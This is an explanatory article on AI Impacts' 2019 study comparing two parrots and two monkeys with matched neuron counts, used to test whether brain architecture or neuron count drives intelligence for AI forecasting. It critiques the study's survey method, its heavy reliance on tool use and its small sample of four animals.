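# Bird and primate brains as evidence for AI forecasting: AI Impacts' 2019 neuron-count study

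## Why AI forecasters compared bird and monkey brains

In AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence*, Tegan McCaslin compared two parrots with two monkeys to learn whether intelligence depends mainly on how many neurons (nerve cells) a brain has or on its architecture, meaning how those neurons connect and group together. AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, put the study online on 11 February 2019, and McCaslin wrote a shorter blog post about it on 28 February. Each parrot was paired with a monkey that had nearly the same number of neurons in its whole brain, and the counts in the larger-brained pair were about twice those in the smaller-brained pair. McCaslin took the counts from published work and asked more than 80 lay people to rate descriptions of how the animals behave in the wild.

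### The evolutionary argument for AI

Parrot brains are relevant to AI forecasting because of an argument that the roboticist Hans Moravec was making in the 1970s and the philosopher David Chalmers restated in 2010. The argument is that because evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process with no foresight, engineers, who have foresight, can probably produce intelligence too, and before long. Moravec compared this with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible before anyone built an aeroplane.

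Carl Shulman, who later gave McCaslin feedback on the parrot study, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this argument premise by premise in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). In one version, engineers rerun evolution on fast computers, and Shulman and Bostrom roughly estimated the computing power this would take. They estimated that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons in total. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶. Shortcuts would reduce the computing power needed, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether by 5 orders of magnitude or 25.

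The remaining version of the argument is looser and makes no claim about computing power. If evolution, a blind search, found intelligence without extraordinary luck, workable designs cannot be very rare, and people searching with some understanding of the problem ought to find one. The argument therefore depends on whether evolution was extraordinarily lucky. Shulman and Bostrom describe a world they call Hard Intelligence, in which only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces human-level minds. The inhabitants of that one planet would see from their own history that evolution had produced intelligence, and so would the inhabitants of a universe where nearly every planet with life produces such minds. This is an observation selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone on them to ask how likely it was.

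The way round the problem is to look for evidence that our existence did not guarantee. Shulman and Bostrom begin with the Self-Sampling Assumption, on which people should reason as if they were a random draw from some class of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Suppose it seems equally likely that echolocation exists on every planet with observers or on only 1 per cent of them. Seeing a bat then shifts the odds to 100 to 1 in favour of every such planet having it. Finding human-level intelligence on our own planet doesn't shift the odds, because every observer would find it on theirs whether it is common or rare. Shulman makes the same point with sonar in his slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*

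Crow intelligence, like sonar in bats and dolphins, is an example of convergent evolution, the independent appearance of the same ability in separate lineages. One crow, named Betty, bent a wire into a hook to fetch food. Convergent evolution is important to the argument because intelligence outside the human line is better evidence than our own of how easily intelligence evolves. Humans could not ask that question without being intelligent themselves, but they would be here to ask it whether or not crows could make hooks.

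Evidence from animals carries that weight only for people who accept the Self-Sampling Assumption or something like it. Under the main rival, the Self-Indication Assumption, one's existence also favours hypotheses on which many observers exist. Hard Intelligence then starts at a disadvantage of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, and no fact about animals could make much difference. Shulman and Bostrom grant that drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from almost no data may seem objectionable, and they spend much of the paper on what the evolutionary record shows without the Self-Indication Assumption.

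Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Humans and crows diverged about 300 million years ago, and humans and elephants about 100 million. Octopuses, crows and elephants all came to learn, remember and use tools. It is therefore unlikely that a "hard step", a change so improbable that it would never happen on most planets like Earth, lies between the worm's nervous system and a crow's abilities, because it would have had to happen several times on one planet. Shulman lists the remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, there may be a hard step between the cleverest animals and humans, or the improbable change may have come early, in an ancestral nervous system that happened to be easy to extend.

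Timing narrows this a little further. The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* rises roughly as *t*ⁿ, so a planet that needs many of them will usually finish close to the end of its habitable life. Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left. Shulman and Bostrom cite a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that, with seven hard steps, only 21 per cent of planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. Under the same model, it is very unlikely that more than one hard step fell in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, but one remains possible.

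The most important caveat for birds is that an animal may behave intelligently using algorithms that nobody could scale up to human level, much as a chess program can beat any human at chess but adapt badly to other tasks. If crow brains are like that, how easily they evolved is weak evidence about how hard human-level AI is to build. Shulman and Bostrom add that all these lineages inherited neurons, and perhaps some obscure genetic machinery, from a common ancestor. Eyes, similarly, evolved many times but always use the same family of light-sensitive proteins.

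McCaslin's comparison addresses part of this worry. A list of clever things that birds do doesn't show whether their brain architecture is good or merely adequate, but a comparison at equal neuron counts might. It could not settle the matter, because the macaw in the study has 3.1 billion neurons, the most in the bird data McCaslin used, while a human has 86 billion. AI Impacts says that the demands of flight, a lack of suitable niches or chance might explain why bird brains don't have more neurons, but that a limit in the architecture might explain it equally well.

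### Counting neurons

Comparing brains by neuron count requires counting the neurons, which was slow until the mid-2000s. Anatomists cut a brain into thin slices, counted cells in samples and scaled up. In 2005, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a quicker method. The method, explained in *The Isotropic Fractionator* (Herculano-Houzel, 2014), assumes that every cell has exactly one nucleus. The researcher hardens the brain in fixative for two weeks or more, then grinds it in a detergent that dissolves the cell membranes but leaves the nuclei whole. The researcher then adds a fluorescent dye to make the nuclei visible, shakes the liquid to spread them evenly, counts them in a few tiny samples and scales up to the full volume to get the number of cells in the brain. An antibody then marks NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most kinds of neuron and of no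 other cells. Multiplying the total by the marked fraction gives the number of neurons.

Repeat estimates for the same structure differ by less than 10 per cent, and two independent groups got similar results with the older method. However, NeuN misses a few cell types. The procedure also destroys the architecture, so it can supply only the neuron counts, and McCaslin wanted to compare both.

Neuron counts showed that brain size, which researchers had long used as a stand-in for the number of neurons, is an unreliable one. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) showed that the relation between the two differs from one group of mammals to another. In rodents, brain mass grows as the neuron count raised to the power 1.55. In primates the exponent is about 1.06, so brain mass is nearly proportional to neuron count. A rodent brain with ten times the neurons is 35 times as heavy,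 while a primate brain is only 11 times as heavy, because rodent neurons get larger as they become more numerous and primate neurons barely grow. A rodent brain with a human's 86 billion neurons would weigh 35 kilograms. A capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion neurons and a capybara has 1.6 billion, even though the monkey's brain weighs 52 grams and the capybara's weighs 75.

Herculano-Houzel's team first based the primate rule on neuron counts from only six species, from the marmoset to the macaque, along with the closely related tree shrew, according to BioNumbers' *Comparative cellular composition of the brain of the tree shrew*. Five more primate species later fit the same rule, and humans roughly did too. Other mammals vary more than AI Impacts suggests when it calls primates the only order exempt from the rule that larger brains have larger neurons. In insectivores such as moles, whole-brain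 mass rises almost in proportion to the number of neurons, as in primates. Primates stand out in the cerebral cortex, which in insectivores follows a pattern closer to that of rodents.

Birds were the biggest problem for the idea that brain size predicts intelligence. In *Bird brains*, Chappell (2016) describes an experiment in which animals had to get food from a transparent tube by going round to the open end instead of grabbing at it through the wall. Ravens did as well as chimpanzees, whose brains are more than 25 times larger. Larger-brained birds tended to score better than other birds, but this relation did not hold between birds and primates.

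*Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz, Kocourek, Lučan and colleagues, 2016) offered an explanation the same year. It applied the counting method to birds and found that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Parrot brains also stay dense as they get bigger. According to MRCVSonline's *Parrot and songbird brains 'contain more neurons than primates'*, they range from 1.15 grams with 227 million neurons to 20.73 grams with 3.14 billion, which is about 18 times the mass for 14 times the neurons. A rodent brain with 14 times the neurons would be nearly 60 times as heavy. In Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term 'bird brain'* (2016), Herculano-Houzel suggests that birds can fit in so many neurons because most stay small and connect locally, and only a few grow large enough to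 make long connections.

Neurons are also distributed differently in bird and mammal brains. In mammals, most neurons are in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain. The human cerebral cortex makes up 82 per cent of the brain's mass but holds 19 per cent of its neurons. Parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, for each one in the cerebellum, compared with 0.26 in mammals, according to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*. Two animals with the same total may therefore have very different numbers of neurons in the region most closely tied to planning and problem-solving. However, the squirrel monkey, one of the four animals in McCaslin's study, has 41 per cent of its neurons in its cortex, an unusually large share for a mammal.

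### Two designs for a forebrain

The pallium is also where bird and mammal brains differ in structure. Both groups inherited the spinal cord, hindbrain and midbrain from a common ancestor, and the lower part of the forebrain is much alike in both. Most of a mammal's pallium is neocortex, a sheet of six layers in which neurons also line up in vertical columns. A bird's pallium has large clusters of neurons instead of this sheet. *Primates vs birds* (McCaslin, 2019) says that under the microscope the tissue looks like a "structureless blob".

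Anatomists long thought the bird forebrain was primitive. Scientific American's *Bird Brains Have as Many Neurons as Some Primates* traces the mistake to Ludwig Edinger, who about a century earlier thought that evolution adds newer, more intelligent parts on top of older ones. He named much of the bird forebrain after the striatum, a region involved in instinct and basic movement. On that view, an animal without a cortex could not think. Güntürkün and Bugnyar (2016), in *Cognition without Cortex*, review the evidence that refuted it. Crows and parrots match apes on many tests of memory, self-control and reasoning, so these abilities cannot require a layered cortex.

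The value of the comparison depends on how different the two designs are. The more their circuits have in common, the less evidence equal performance by parrots and monkeys would provide about the range of designs that work. The lineages separated about 300 million years ago, and neuroanatomists still dispute how much of the pallium each evolved afterwards. AI Impacts describes the bird pallium as having no layers or columns, but notes that the most common kind of neuron in mammalian cortex is also common there. Güntürkün and Bugnyar had already reported wiring much like that of mammals, and a hidden layering in some sensory areas, which later work has confirmed.

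### What each result would have meant

AI Impacts sorts explanations of why some species are smarter than others into two families. "More is Better" covers explanations based on quantity, whether of brain size, brain size relative to the body, or the number of neurons or connections. McCaslin thought neuron count was the simplest of these that fits the evidence. "Structural Improvements" covers explanations based on design, such as a relatively larger forebrain, neurons arranged in layers instead of clusters, folding of the cortex, or subtler changes in how cells develop and fire. Both surely played some part in evolution, but nobody knew how much of the difference between species each explained. When the bird counts came out, Herculano-Houzel herself acknowledged that the link between neuron count and intelligence was not yet firmly established.

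If monkeys had clearly outperformed parrots with the same number of neurons, that would have suggested a design bottleneck. Having enough neurons, and enough energy to run them, would not have been sufficient, and the primate design would have looked like a rare find. A clear win for the parrots would also have shown that design matters, but it would have challenged the view that the primate line is special.

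A tie between bird and primate brains would have meant, at the least, that more than one architecture can support this level of intelligence. AI Impacts also suggests, in what it calls speculation, that working designs might be fairly easy to find once a brain has enough neurons or energy, which would make hardware the bottleneck. Neuron count and energy use are linked because, in mammals, neurons in a given part of the brain use about the same energy whatever their size. McCaslin was more cautious in the blog post, writing that a tie would show only that evolution happened on two independent solutions, not that brains are easy to get right.

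The study leaves most of the step from there to AI implicit. It cites Shulman and Bostrom, mentions hard steps and borrows the word "hardware", but never argues from a result about parrots to a conclusion about computers. The missing argument is presumably that if neurons were scarce and good designs were easy to find, researchers with enough computing power should find a workable design without very deep insight, so forecasters should pay most attention to the growth of computing. If good designs were scarce, progress depends on ideas, which are harder to predict. Each link is open to doubt. A computer's operations are not neurons, and what was easy for natural selection over hundreds of millions of years may not be easy for a laboratory. McCaslin also doesn't estimate how much a tie, or a win for either side, should change a forecast.

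## How the 2019 study compared two parrots with two monkeys

The two matched pairs in AI Impacts' study form a two-by-two design, which varies both architecture and neuron count.

| | Monkey | Parrot |
|---|---|---|
| Larger brain | Squirrel monkey (*Saimiri*), 3.2 billion neurons | Blue-and-yellow macaw (*Ara*), 3.1 billion |
| Smaller brain | Owl monkey (*Aotus*), 1.5 billion | Grey parrot (*Psittacus*), 1.6 billion |

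Comparing one parrot with one monkey could have shown which performed better, but not whether the difference was large. With two species of each, one having about twice as many neurons as the other, readers can compare the gap between architectures with the gap that doubling the neurons produces. The most informative result would have been the smaller animal of one kind outperforming the larger animal of the other. If grey parrots had seemed cleverer than squirrel monkeys, their architecture would have made up for having half as many neurons. That would be much stronger evidence of a better architecture than if they had only seemed cleverer than owl monkeys, which have about as many neurons as they do.

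This reasoning assumes that more neurons bring more intelligence within a single architecture. AI Impacts considered that settled by its own earlier work on brain size, but not everyone agrees. The German Primate Center's *Primate brain size does not predict their intelligence* (2020) describes a study in which Claudia Fichtel and colleagues compared lemurs with monkeys and apes on a standard set of cognitive tests. The researchers said that many more species need testing, and their result concerns brain size, not neuron count.

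### Choosing the animals

To be included, a species needed a published neuron count in the range where bird and primate counts overlap, and only five primates had one. Field researchers had reported little about the behaviour of three of them, the northern greater galago, the common marmoset and the grey mouse lemur, which left the squirrel monkey and the owl monkey. The blue-and-yellow macaw was the only bird with as many neurons as the squirrel monkey.

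The grey parrot and the rook, a member of the crow family with 1.5 billion neurons, both matched the owl monkey in neuron count. AI Impacts chose the parrot because of its ancestry. The two monkeys' lineages separated about 30 million years ago, as did those of the macaw and the grey parrot. The macaw and rook lineages separated about 80 million years ago, so their brains have had much longer to diverge in ways unrelated to neuron count. Choosing the parrot made the comparison cleaner but left out the crow family, to which the bird in Shulman and Bostrom's evolutionary argument belonged.

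McCaslin expected a twofold difference in neurons to be large enough to show up in noisy data without making the result trivial. Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, so if intelligence rises with the logarithm of neuron count, a doubling would account for about 63 per cent of the gap in intelligence between them. In AI Impacts' analysis of laboratory tests on primates, a factor of two was roughly the smallest difference that reliably affected measured intelligence. The study could therefore easily have missed an advantage of one architecture over the other if its effect was smaller than that of doubling the neurons.

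The two monkey species may also differ less than twofold in neuron count. The counts came from two squirrel monkeys, two owl monkeys, two grey parrots and one macaw. The two squirrel monkeys' brains averaged 30.2 grams, compared with 24.0 for 216 others that AI Impacts lists. The two owl monkeys' brains averaged 15.7 grams, compared with 17.2 for 288 others. A typical squirrel monkey's brain is therefore 1.4 times as heavy as a typical owl monkey's, but the ratio was 1.9 in the animals whose neurons researchers counted. If neuron count scales with brain mass within a species as it does across primate species, which is uncertain, the typical ratio of squirrel monkey to owl monkey neurons is closer to 1.5 than to 2.

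Reports of behaviour were so patchy that McCaslin collected them for each animal's whole genus, the group of closely related species it belongs to. This is common in research on animal behaviour, and it avoided the problem of species whose names had changed over the past century. Brain sizes in the small-brained genera overlapped little or not at all with those in the large-brained genera, but they did vary within a genus. Average brain mass among macaw species ranged from 12.1 to 25.0 grams, so some of the behaviour that raters judged may have come from birds with far fewer neurons than the macaw in the table, or somewhat more.

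### Collecting the behaviour

Researchers had rarely given the same laboratory test to several bird species, and even more rarely to both birds and primates, so McCaslin compared behaviour in the wild. She followed a method that Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) had used on primates in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*. Reader and colleagues searched more than 4,000 articles from a 75-year period for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from each other, using tools or extracting hidden food, and added published records of tactical deception. Because well-studied species have more reports, they adjusted for the number of articles about each species. Across 62 species, the five measures were correlated, and a single factor, which they interpreted as general intelligence, accounted for 65 per cent of the variation.

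McCaslin kept the premise that species which act intelligently in the laboratory should also do so in the field, but asked people to judge how demanding the reported behaviour was instead of counting reports. McCaslin searched English-language journals for observations of learning, flexibility, problem-solving and social communication in each genus. AI Impacts excluded anything that involved training or interaction with humans, such as the studies of Alex, a grey parrot famous for learning to name objects in English. The rule applied to all four animals, but it removed the best-known evidence of grey parrots' intelligence.

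McCaslin sorted the observations into eight categories. Three concerned the physical environment: tool use, navigation and range, and choice of shelter. The other five were group dynamics, mate dynamics, care of young, play and protection against predators. After a pilot, McCaslin reduced these to four:

- tool use
- navigation and shelter
- social dynamics, which combined group life, mating and a few details of play
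- care of young

The cuts followed the opinions of the online workers in the pilot, who found play and predator avoidance uninformative, although a separate panel of six had put play among the three most important categories. Care of young stayed because raters consistently thought it important, even though McCaslin had found little about it for either parrot and not enough about owl monkeys to write a description.

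Social behaviour featured heavily in the survey partly because some theories hold that competition and cooperation within groups drove the evolution of intelligence. AI Impacts notes that researchers think group size is correlated with intelligence, but Reader and colleagues had found no such relationship in their primate data. Group size explained 4 per cent of the variation in general intelligence and almost none in laboratory performance, and neither result was statistically significant. They accepted that group size is a crude measure of social complexity, so the social category may still have been informative.

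McCaslin found no reports of tool use in wild owl monkeys or wild grey parrots. Following a convention in the field, the study treated unreported tool use as absent, although grey parrots use tools in captivity. AI Impacts suggests that owl monkeys and grey parrots may be too wary of unfamiliar objects to find uses for them, or may use tools too rarely for anyone to have noticed. It advises readers who dislike the convention to treat these two animals' scores as lower bounds. Rooks also use tools in captivity but apparently not in the wild, which Reader and colleagues saw as a sign that tool use can grow out of a general ability. Lack of research cannot fully explain the missing reports, since McCaslin did find reports of tool use in macaws, which were no better studied in the wild. Still, the study treated gaps in the record inconsistently, because it gave owl monkeys a low score when no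 tool use was reported but no score when no childcare was reported.

Researchers had also written more about squirrel monkeys than about any of the other three animals, and much of the information on grey parrots came from two sources by the same author. Primatologists often studied the range and meaning of an animal's calls in detail, while ornithologists treated calls more casually, at least in the articles McCaslin found. AI Impacts warns that this could make birds and primates look more different than they are. Unlike Reader and colleagues, McCaslin did not correct for research effort, and only marked where coverage was unusually good or poor. In the blog post, McCaslin judged that coverage "fell well short of adequate in some categories", but thought the damage was limited because scientists prefer to study complex behaviour, which tends to be the most revealing.

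### Running the survey

For each genus, McCaslin condensed the reports in a category into a short summary, including any details that suggested learning, flexibility or a particular mental strategy. Participants rated the behaviour in each summary on a ten-point scale, comparing it with the other animals' behaviour in the same category. They then rated, on a five-point scale, how much evidence about intelligence each category contained. AI Impacts used this second set of ratings as weights, so categories that participants rated higher counted for more.

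The questionnaire used "cognitive complexity" instead of "intelligence" because lay people often confuse intelligence with being rational or well adapted. It also withheld the animals' brain sizes and, where possible, any details that would identify an animal as a bird or a primate. A description of how an animal nests or travels may still reveal which it is.

Three groups took part. In the pilot, 12 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, answered the long version with all eight categories. So did a hand-picked panel of McCaslin, Paul Christiano, Finan Adamson, Carl Shulman, Chris Olah and Katja Grace. Christiano and Olah are AI researchers, and Grace edited the study. McCaslin had written the descriptions and so knew which animal each one described. Shulman had co-written the evolutionary argument the study was meant to inform. The panel's answers are therefore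 weak evidence of what an impartial reader would conclude.

The final version, with four categories and shorter summaries, went to 104 Mechanical Turk workers. They had to wait before moving to the next page and explain the task in their own words. AI Impacts excluded workers whose answers showed poor comprehension, which left 77.

The study's opening summary reports 83 participants. AI Impacts doesn't explain the figure, but it equals the 77 workers plus the panel of six. If that is its source, it combines two groups that answered different questionnaires, and one group included the study's author. The study reports each group's results separately, so the combined figure affects only how large the survey appears.

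### Whether lay ratings can measure intelligence

AI Impacts acknowledges that the survey falls far short of a validated intelligence test. To support using lay judgement, it cites studies of how well people rate each other's intelligence. Ratings by spouses had a correlation of 0.6 with intelligence-test scores, ratings by acquaintances 0.3, and ratings by strangers who had watched a short video of the person reading aloud 0.38. A correlation of 0.3 means that the ratings account for 9 per cent of the variation in test scores, and a correlation of 0.6 means they account for 36 per cent.

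The highest of these figures comes from the smallest study, Bailey and Mettetal's *Perceived intelligence in married partners* (1977), which tested only twenty couples. With so few couples, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. The figure for strangers comes from Borkenau and Liebler's *Convergence of Stranger Ratings of Personality and Intelligence* (1993), which found that strangers' ratings were related to test scores only if the strangers had seen a film with sound. Hearing someone speak evidently helps, and a written summary of a macaw's habits includes nothing similar. Bratko, Pocrnić and Butković (2020), in *Twins Assessing Their Own and Parental Intelligence*, report a correlation of 0.29 for acquaintances' ratings and conclude that such ratings cannot replace validated tests.

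Judgements get worse when raters have less information. In *Detection of Psychopathic Traits in Emotional Faces*, 89 people judged intelligence from pictures of faces, and their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.13 with scores on a reasoning test. Individual raters' correlations ranged from −0.44 to 0.46.

Averaging many people's answers, as AI Impacts did, cancels out their individual errors, but not the errors they share. *Perceived Intelligence Is Associated with Measured Intelligence in Men but Not Women* shows that shared errors can be large. Male and female raters agreed closely about which of 80 faces looked intelligent (a correlation of 0.88). Their ratings also correlated with the faces' attractiveness (0.76), and for women's faces they were unrelated to measured intelligence. In the blog post, McCaslin was encouraged that "a bunch of random people" had roughly agreed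 on which animals were smartest. Their agreement shows that the descriptions gave people a similar impression, but that impression may not have been accurate.

AI Impacts expected its results to be weaker than those for human subjects, "but not radically so". People judging other people can compare them with their own experience and pick up on signs of status, which reflect many earlier judgements by others. But AI Impacts also saw advantages in judging animals. The human studies used college students, who differ little in intelligence, while species may differ a great deal. Raters also have no reason to resent a parrot's abilities, as they might a rival's, and the survey showed them a wider range of behaviour than they would see in an acquaintance. It is reasonable to expect species in general to differ more than students do, but nobody knew how much these four animals differed in intelligence,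 and the survey was supposed to find out.

The other support comes from field reports of primates, which AI Impacts says had a correlation of 0.7 with laboratory results. The laboratory data came from the psychologist Robert Deaner and colleagues. According to Discover's *What Are the Smartest Primates?*, Deaner ranked 24 groups of primates on nine types of task and found that very few did well on one type and badly on the others. Reader and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.6 between their field measure and Deaner's laboratory measure across 18 species, or about 0.5 after adjusting for the species' shared ancestry. Their closest figure to 0.7 is 0.73, which describes how strongly the laboratory scores were tied to a general factor calculated partly from those same scores. Comparisons with an older collection of laboratory results gave correlations of 0.89 and 0.95.

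Even the highest of these figures would validate a different method from the 2019 study's. Reader and colleagues counted reports, adjusted for research effort and compared primates only with other primates. They warned that comparing distant groups with very different brain architectures would be problematic, though they noted that innovation, tool use and relative forebrain size are related in similar ways in birds and primates. Their results don't show that online workers can judge an animal's intelligence by reading a paragraph about it.

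AI Impacts says that nobody had validated the survey method, because there was too little test data on the four animals to check it. It proposes trying the method on species whose ranking is better known, such as humans and chimpanzees, or on primates that laboratory tests have already ranked. McCaslin could have made a partial check in 2019 by comparing the survey's ratings with the scores Reader and colleagues had given squirrel monkeys and owl monkeys, but did not. In a footnote, a reviewer makes a more modest defence of the method, arguing that forecasters were already guessing how far AI systems were from general intelligence by looking at what the systems could do, and that a structured survey improves on that.

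## What the survey found and how much it can show

The panel of six ranked the squirrel monkey first, the macaw a close second, the grey parrot third and the owl monkey last. AI Impacts reports strong agreement in most categories that the owl monkey belonged below the other three, reasonably good agreement that the grey parrot belonged below the squirrel monkey and the macaw, and weaker agreement on which of those two came first. Both larger-brained animals therefore ranked above both smaller-brained ones. But the panel also put the grey parrot clearly above the owl monkey, although the two have similar numbers of neurons.

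The results from the 77 online workers in the final survey were less clear-cut. The table gives the differences between their average ratings on the ten-point scale.

| | Squirrel monkey minus owl monkey | Macaw minus grey parrot | Squirrel monkey minus macaw | Owl monkey minus grey parrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 3.7 | 3.6 | 0.1 | shared score |
| Navigation and shelter | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
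| Social dynamics | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Care of young | no data | −0.4 | 0.1 | no data |

Tool use produced by far the largest differences. The larger-brained animal scored 3.7 points higher among the monkeys and 3.6 points higher among the parrots (p < 0.001 for both). The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if raters on average saw no difference. The squirrel monkey and the macaw scored almost the same (p = 0.79). The owl monkey and the grey parrot had a single score between them, because nobody had reported either using tools in the wild, so this category could not separate them.

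Monkeys did better on navigation and shelter, by 1.0 point in each pair (p < 0.01). The smaller-brained monkey and the smaller-brained parrot each scored half a point above their larger-brained relatives, though neither gap was statistically significant. AI Impacts found relatively little about how far the two parrots range, so some of the monkeys' lead may come from thin descriptions of the parrots. AI Impacts notes that navigating in the air may take different skills from navigating on land.

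Parrots scored higher than monkeys on social behaviour, by 0.9 points in the small-brained pair (p < 0.01) and 0.8 in the large-brained pair (p = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). Uneven research is a less likely explanation here, because the primatologists' fuller reports of calls should have raised the monkeys' scores. On care of young, no two animals differed by more than 0.4 points, and none of the differences was significant.

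### How much depends on tool use

The result depends heavily on tool use. Averaged across these categories, with each counting equally, the larger-brained squirrel monkey leads the owl monkey by about 1.3 points, and the larger-brained macaw leads the grey parrot by about 0.8. AI Impacts did not calculate these averages, but they follow from its published figures. Without tool use, the squirrel monkey's lead shrinks to 0.05 and the macaw falls 0.13 behind. The effect of brain size looks bigger in monkeys than in parrots only because the parrots have a score for care of young and the owl monkey doesn't. On the three categories that cover all four animals, the leads are 1.3 for the squirrel monkey and 1.2 for the macaw.

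The average gap between monkeys and parrots is small whether or not tool use is included. Monkeys lead by about 0.1 in the large-brained pair and 0.05 in the small-brained pair.

AI Impacts' weighting makes tool use count for even more, because raters scored its importance 0.6 to 1.0 points above that of the other three categories on the five-point scale. In its opening summary, AI Impacts acknowledges that the larger-brained animals' lead comes from tool use and calls the other results mixed. It is less careful in its conclusion, where it says that participants were much better able to tell large-brained animals from small-brained ones than birds from primates. In the survey, that is true only for tool use. On navigation and social behaviour, the gaps between matched monkeys and parrots (0.8 to 1.0 points) were larger than the gaps between large and small brains (0.5 to 0.6).

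So the size effect depends on the one category in which AI Impacts treated a lack of reports as a lack of ability. AI Impacts concedes that comparing a behaviour with nothing may have inflated the differences. It also thinks that owl monkeys and grey parrots probably solve similar problems in ways too subtle for observers to mention. It still finds the pattern striking, because there was strong evidence of spontaneous tool use in both larger-brained animals, while no field report on the smaller-brained animals described anything comparable.

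The pattern is less striking than it sounds because it rests on only four animals. If two of the four used tools and tool use were unrelated to neuron count, the tool users would be the two larger-brained animals one time in six.

Later work on parrots also gives reason to think that some species use tools even though nobody has reported it. Bastos, Claessens and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence of self-care tooling and phylogenetic modeling*, searched YouTube for videos of parrots using objects to care for their own bodies. They found 17 species that nobody had previously recorded using tools, which raised the known total from 11 to 28, or from 3 to 7 per cent of parrot species. Their model of the parrot family tree suggests that between 11 and 17 per cent may be capable of tool use. It still seems uncommon in parrots, but researchers had overlooked most of the species now known to do it.

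Leaving out captive animals strongly affected the result, although AI Impacts had a sensible reason to do so, since captive animals learn from people. The grey parrot, for example, uses tools in captivity. If AI Impacts had counted that evidence, and raters had thought as highly of it as they did of the macaw's tool use, the macaw's average lead over the grey parrot would have disappeared. The grey parrot would also have matched the squirrel monkey, which has twice as many neurons, and led the owl monkey by more than a point. That would have looked like evidence that parrots have a better brain architecture.

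### Seventy-seven raters, four animals

The small p-values make the results look more secure than they are, because they measure only how consistently 77 people rated a particular set of descriptions. With only two monkeys and two parrots, the survey can't show how consistently the two groups differ.

Psychologists and neuroscientists often make this mistake. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* discusses it in brain-imaging experiments, where researchers record people's responses to pictures or other stimuli. Most researchers would distrust a comparison between five highly variable people and five others, but many compare equally small sets of stimuli. Their standard analysis allows for chance variation among the people but not among the stimuli, which in the parrot study are the animals.

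Recruiting more raters would not have solved the problem, because the survey would still have covered only two monkeys and two parrots. With a hundred times as many raters, the margin of error would have been a tenth as wide, and even the 0.1 gap in tool use between the squirrel monkey and the macaw could have become statistically significant.

The number of animals is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of raters. Both monkeys outscored both parrots on navigation and shelter, and both parrots outscored both monkeys on social behaviour. Even if the four animals were ranked at random, two of the same kind would take the top two places a third of the time.

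AI Impacts says that four genera are too few for strong conclusions, since species with the same general architecture may differ in other features of their brains. It suggests comparing primates with the crow family, a recently evolved group of generalists that may have structural improvements of its own. It adds that both monkeys are from the Americas and their brains may differ from those of African and Asian primates.

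### What a tie can show

The survey's other main result is that raters saw no overall difference between monkeys and parrots, but this does not establish that the two are equal. Halsey (2025) reminds biologists in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no difference but never for it. A high p-value may mean that no difference exists, or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect one.

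*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* recommends equivalence tests for researchers who want to show that a difference is negligible. They decide how large a difference would have to be to matter, then test whether the data rule out one that large. AI Impacts did not do this, but its figures allow a rough check. It reports most differences with a margin of ±0.4, which it doesn't define but which fits a standard error. On that reading, with an unlimited number of similar raters, the gap in tool use between the squirrel monkey and the macaw could have been anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.9 points. That range is narrow compared with the 3.6-point gap between the macaw and the grey parrot, so raters do seem to have regarded the monkey and the macaw as near equals in tool use.

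The check is less favourable for care of young. The gap between the squirrel monkey and the macaw in that category could have been anywhere from −0.5 to 0.7 points, while the two parrots, one with twice as many neurons as the other, differed by only 0.4 points. The data therefore don't show whether architecture matters more or less than neuron count for care of young.

Monkeys scored higher on navigation and parrots on social behaviour, and these differences cancel out in the overall tie. That result also depends on how many categories of each kind the survey includes. AI Impacts merged navigation with shelter partly to balance a survey that was heavy on social behaviour. With the same scores, the parrots would lead in both pairs if social behaviour counted twice, and the monkeys would if the combined navigation and shelter category did.

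AI Impacts says it saw no strong evidence of specialised intelligence, meaning that neither the birds nor the primates were clearly better at any particular kind of demanding behaviour. Its own ratings fit that claim poorly, although two birds and two primates are too few to establish a specialisation. It allows that individual species may have specialised abilities. In its example, an owl monkey's brain and a grey parrot's brain, each put into an ostrich, might cope equally well with an ostrich's life, even though the owl monkey's brain would do much worse than the grey parrot's at living as a grey parrot.

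### Neurons in the pallium

The pairs are well matched only if neurons everywhere in the brain count equally, because parrots have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium than monkeys do.

*Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* reports separate neuron counts for each brain region, as Herculano-Houzel's team had done for the two monkeys in 2007. Comparing the birds and monkeys by region gives a different result from comparing their totals.

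| | Whole brain | Pallium (cortex in monkeys) | Share in pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 3.1 billion | 1.92 billion | 61% |
| Squirrel monkey | 3.2 billion | 1.34 billion | 41% |
| Grey parrot | 1.6 billion | 0.85 billion | 54% |
| Owl monkey | 1.5 billion | 0.44 billion | 30% |

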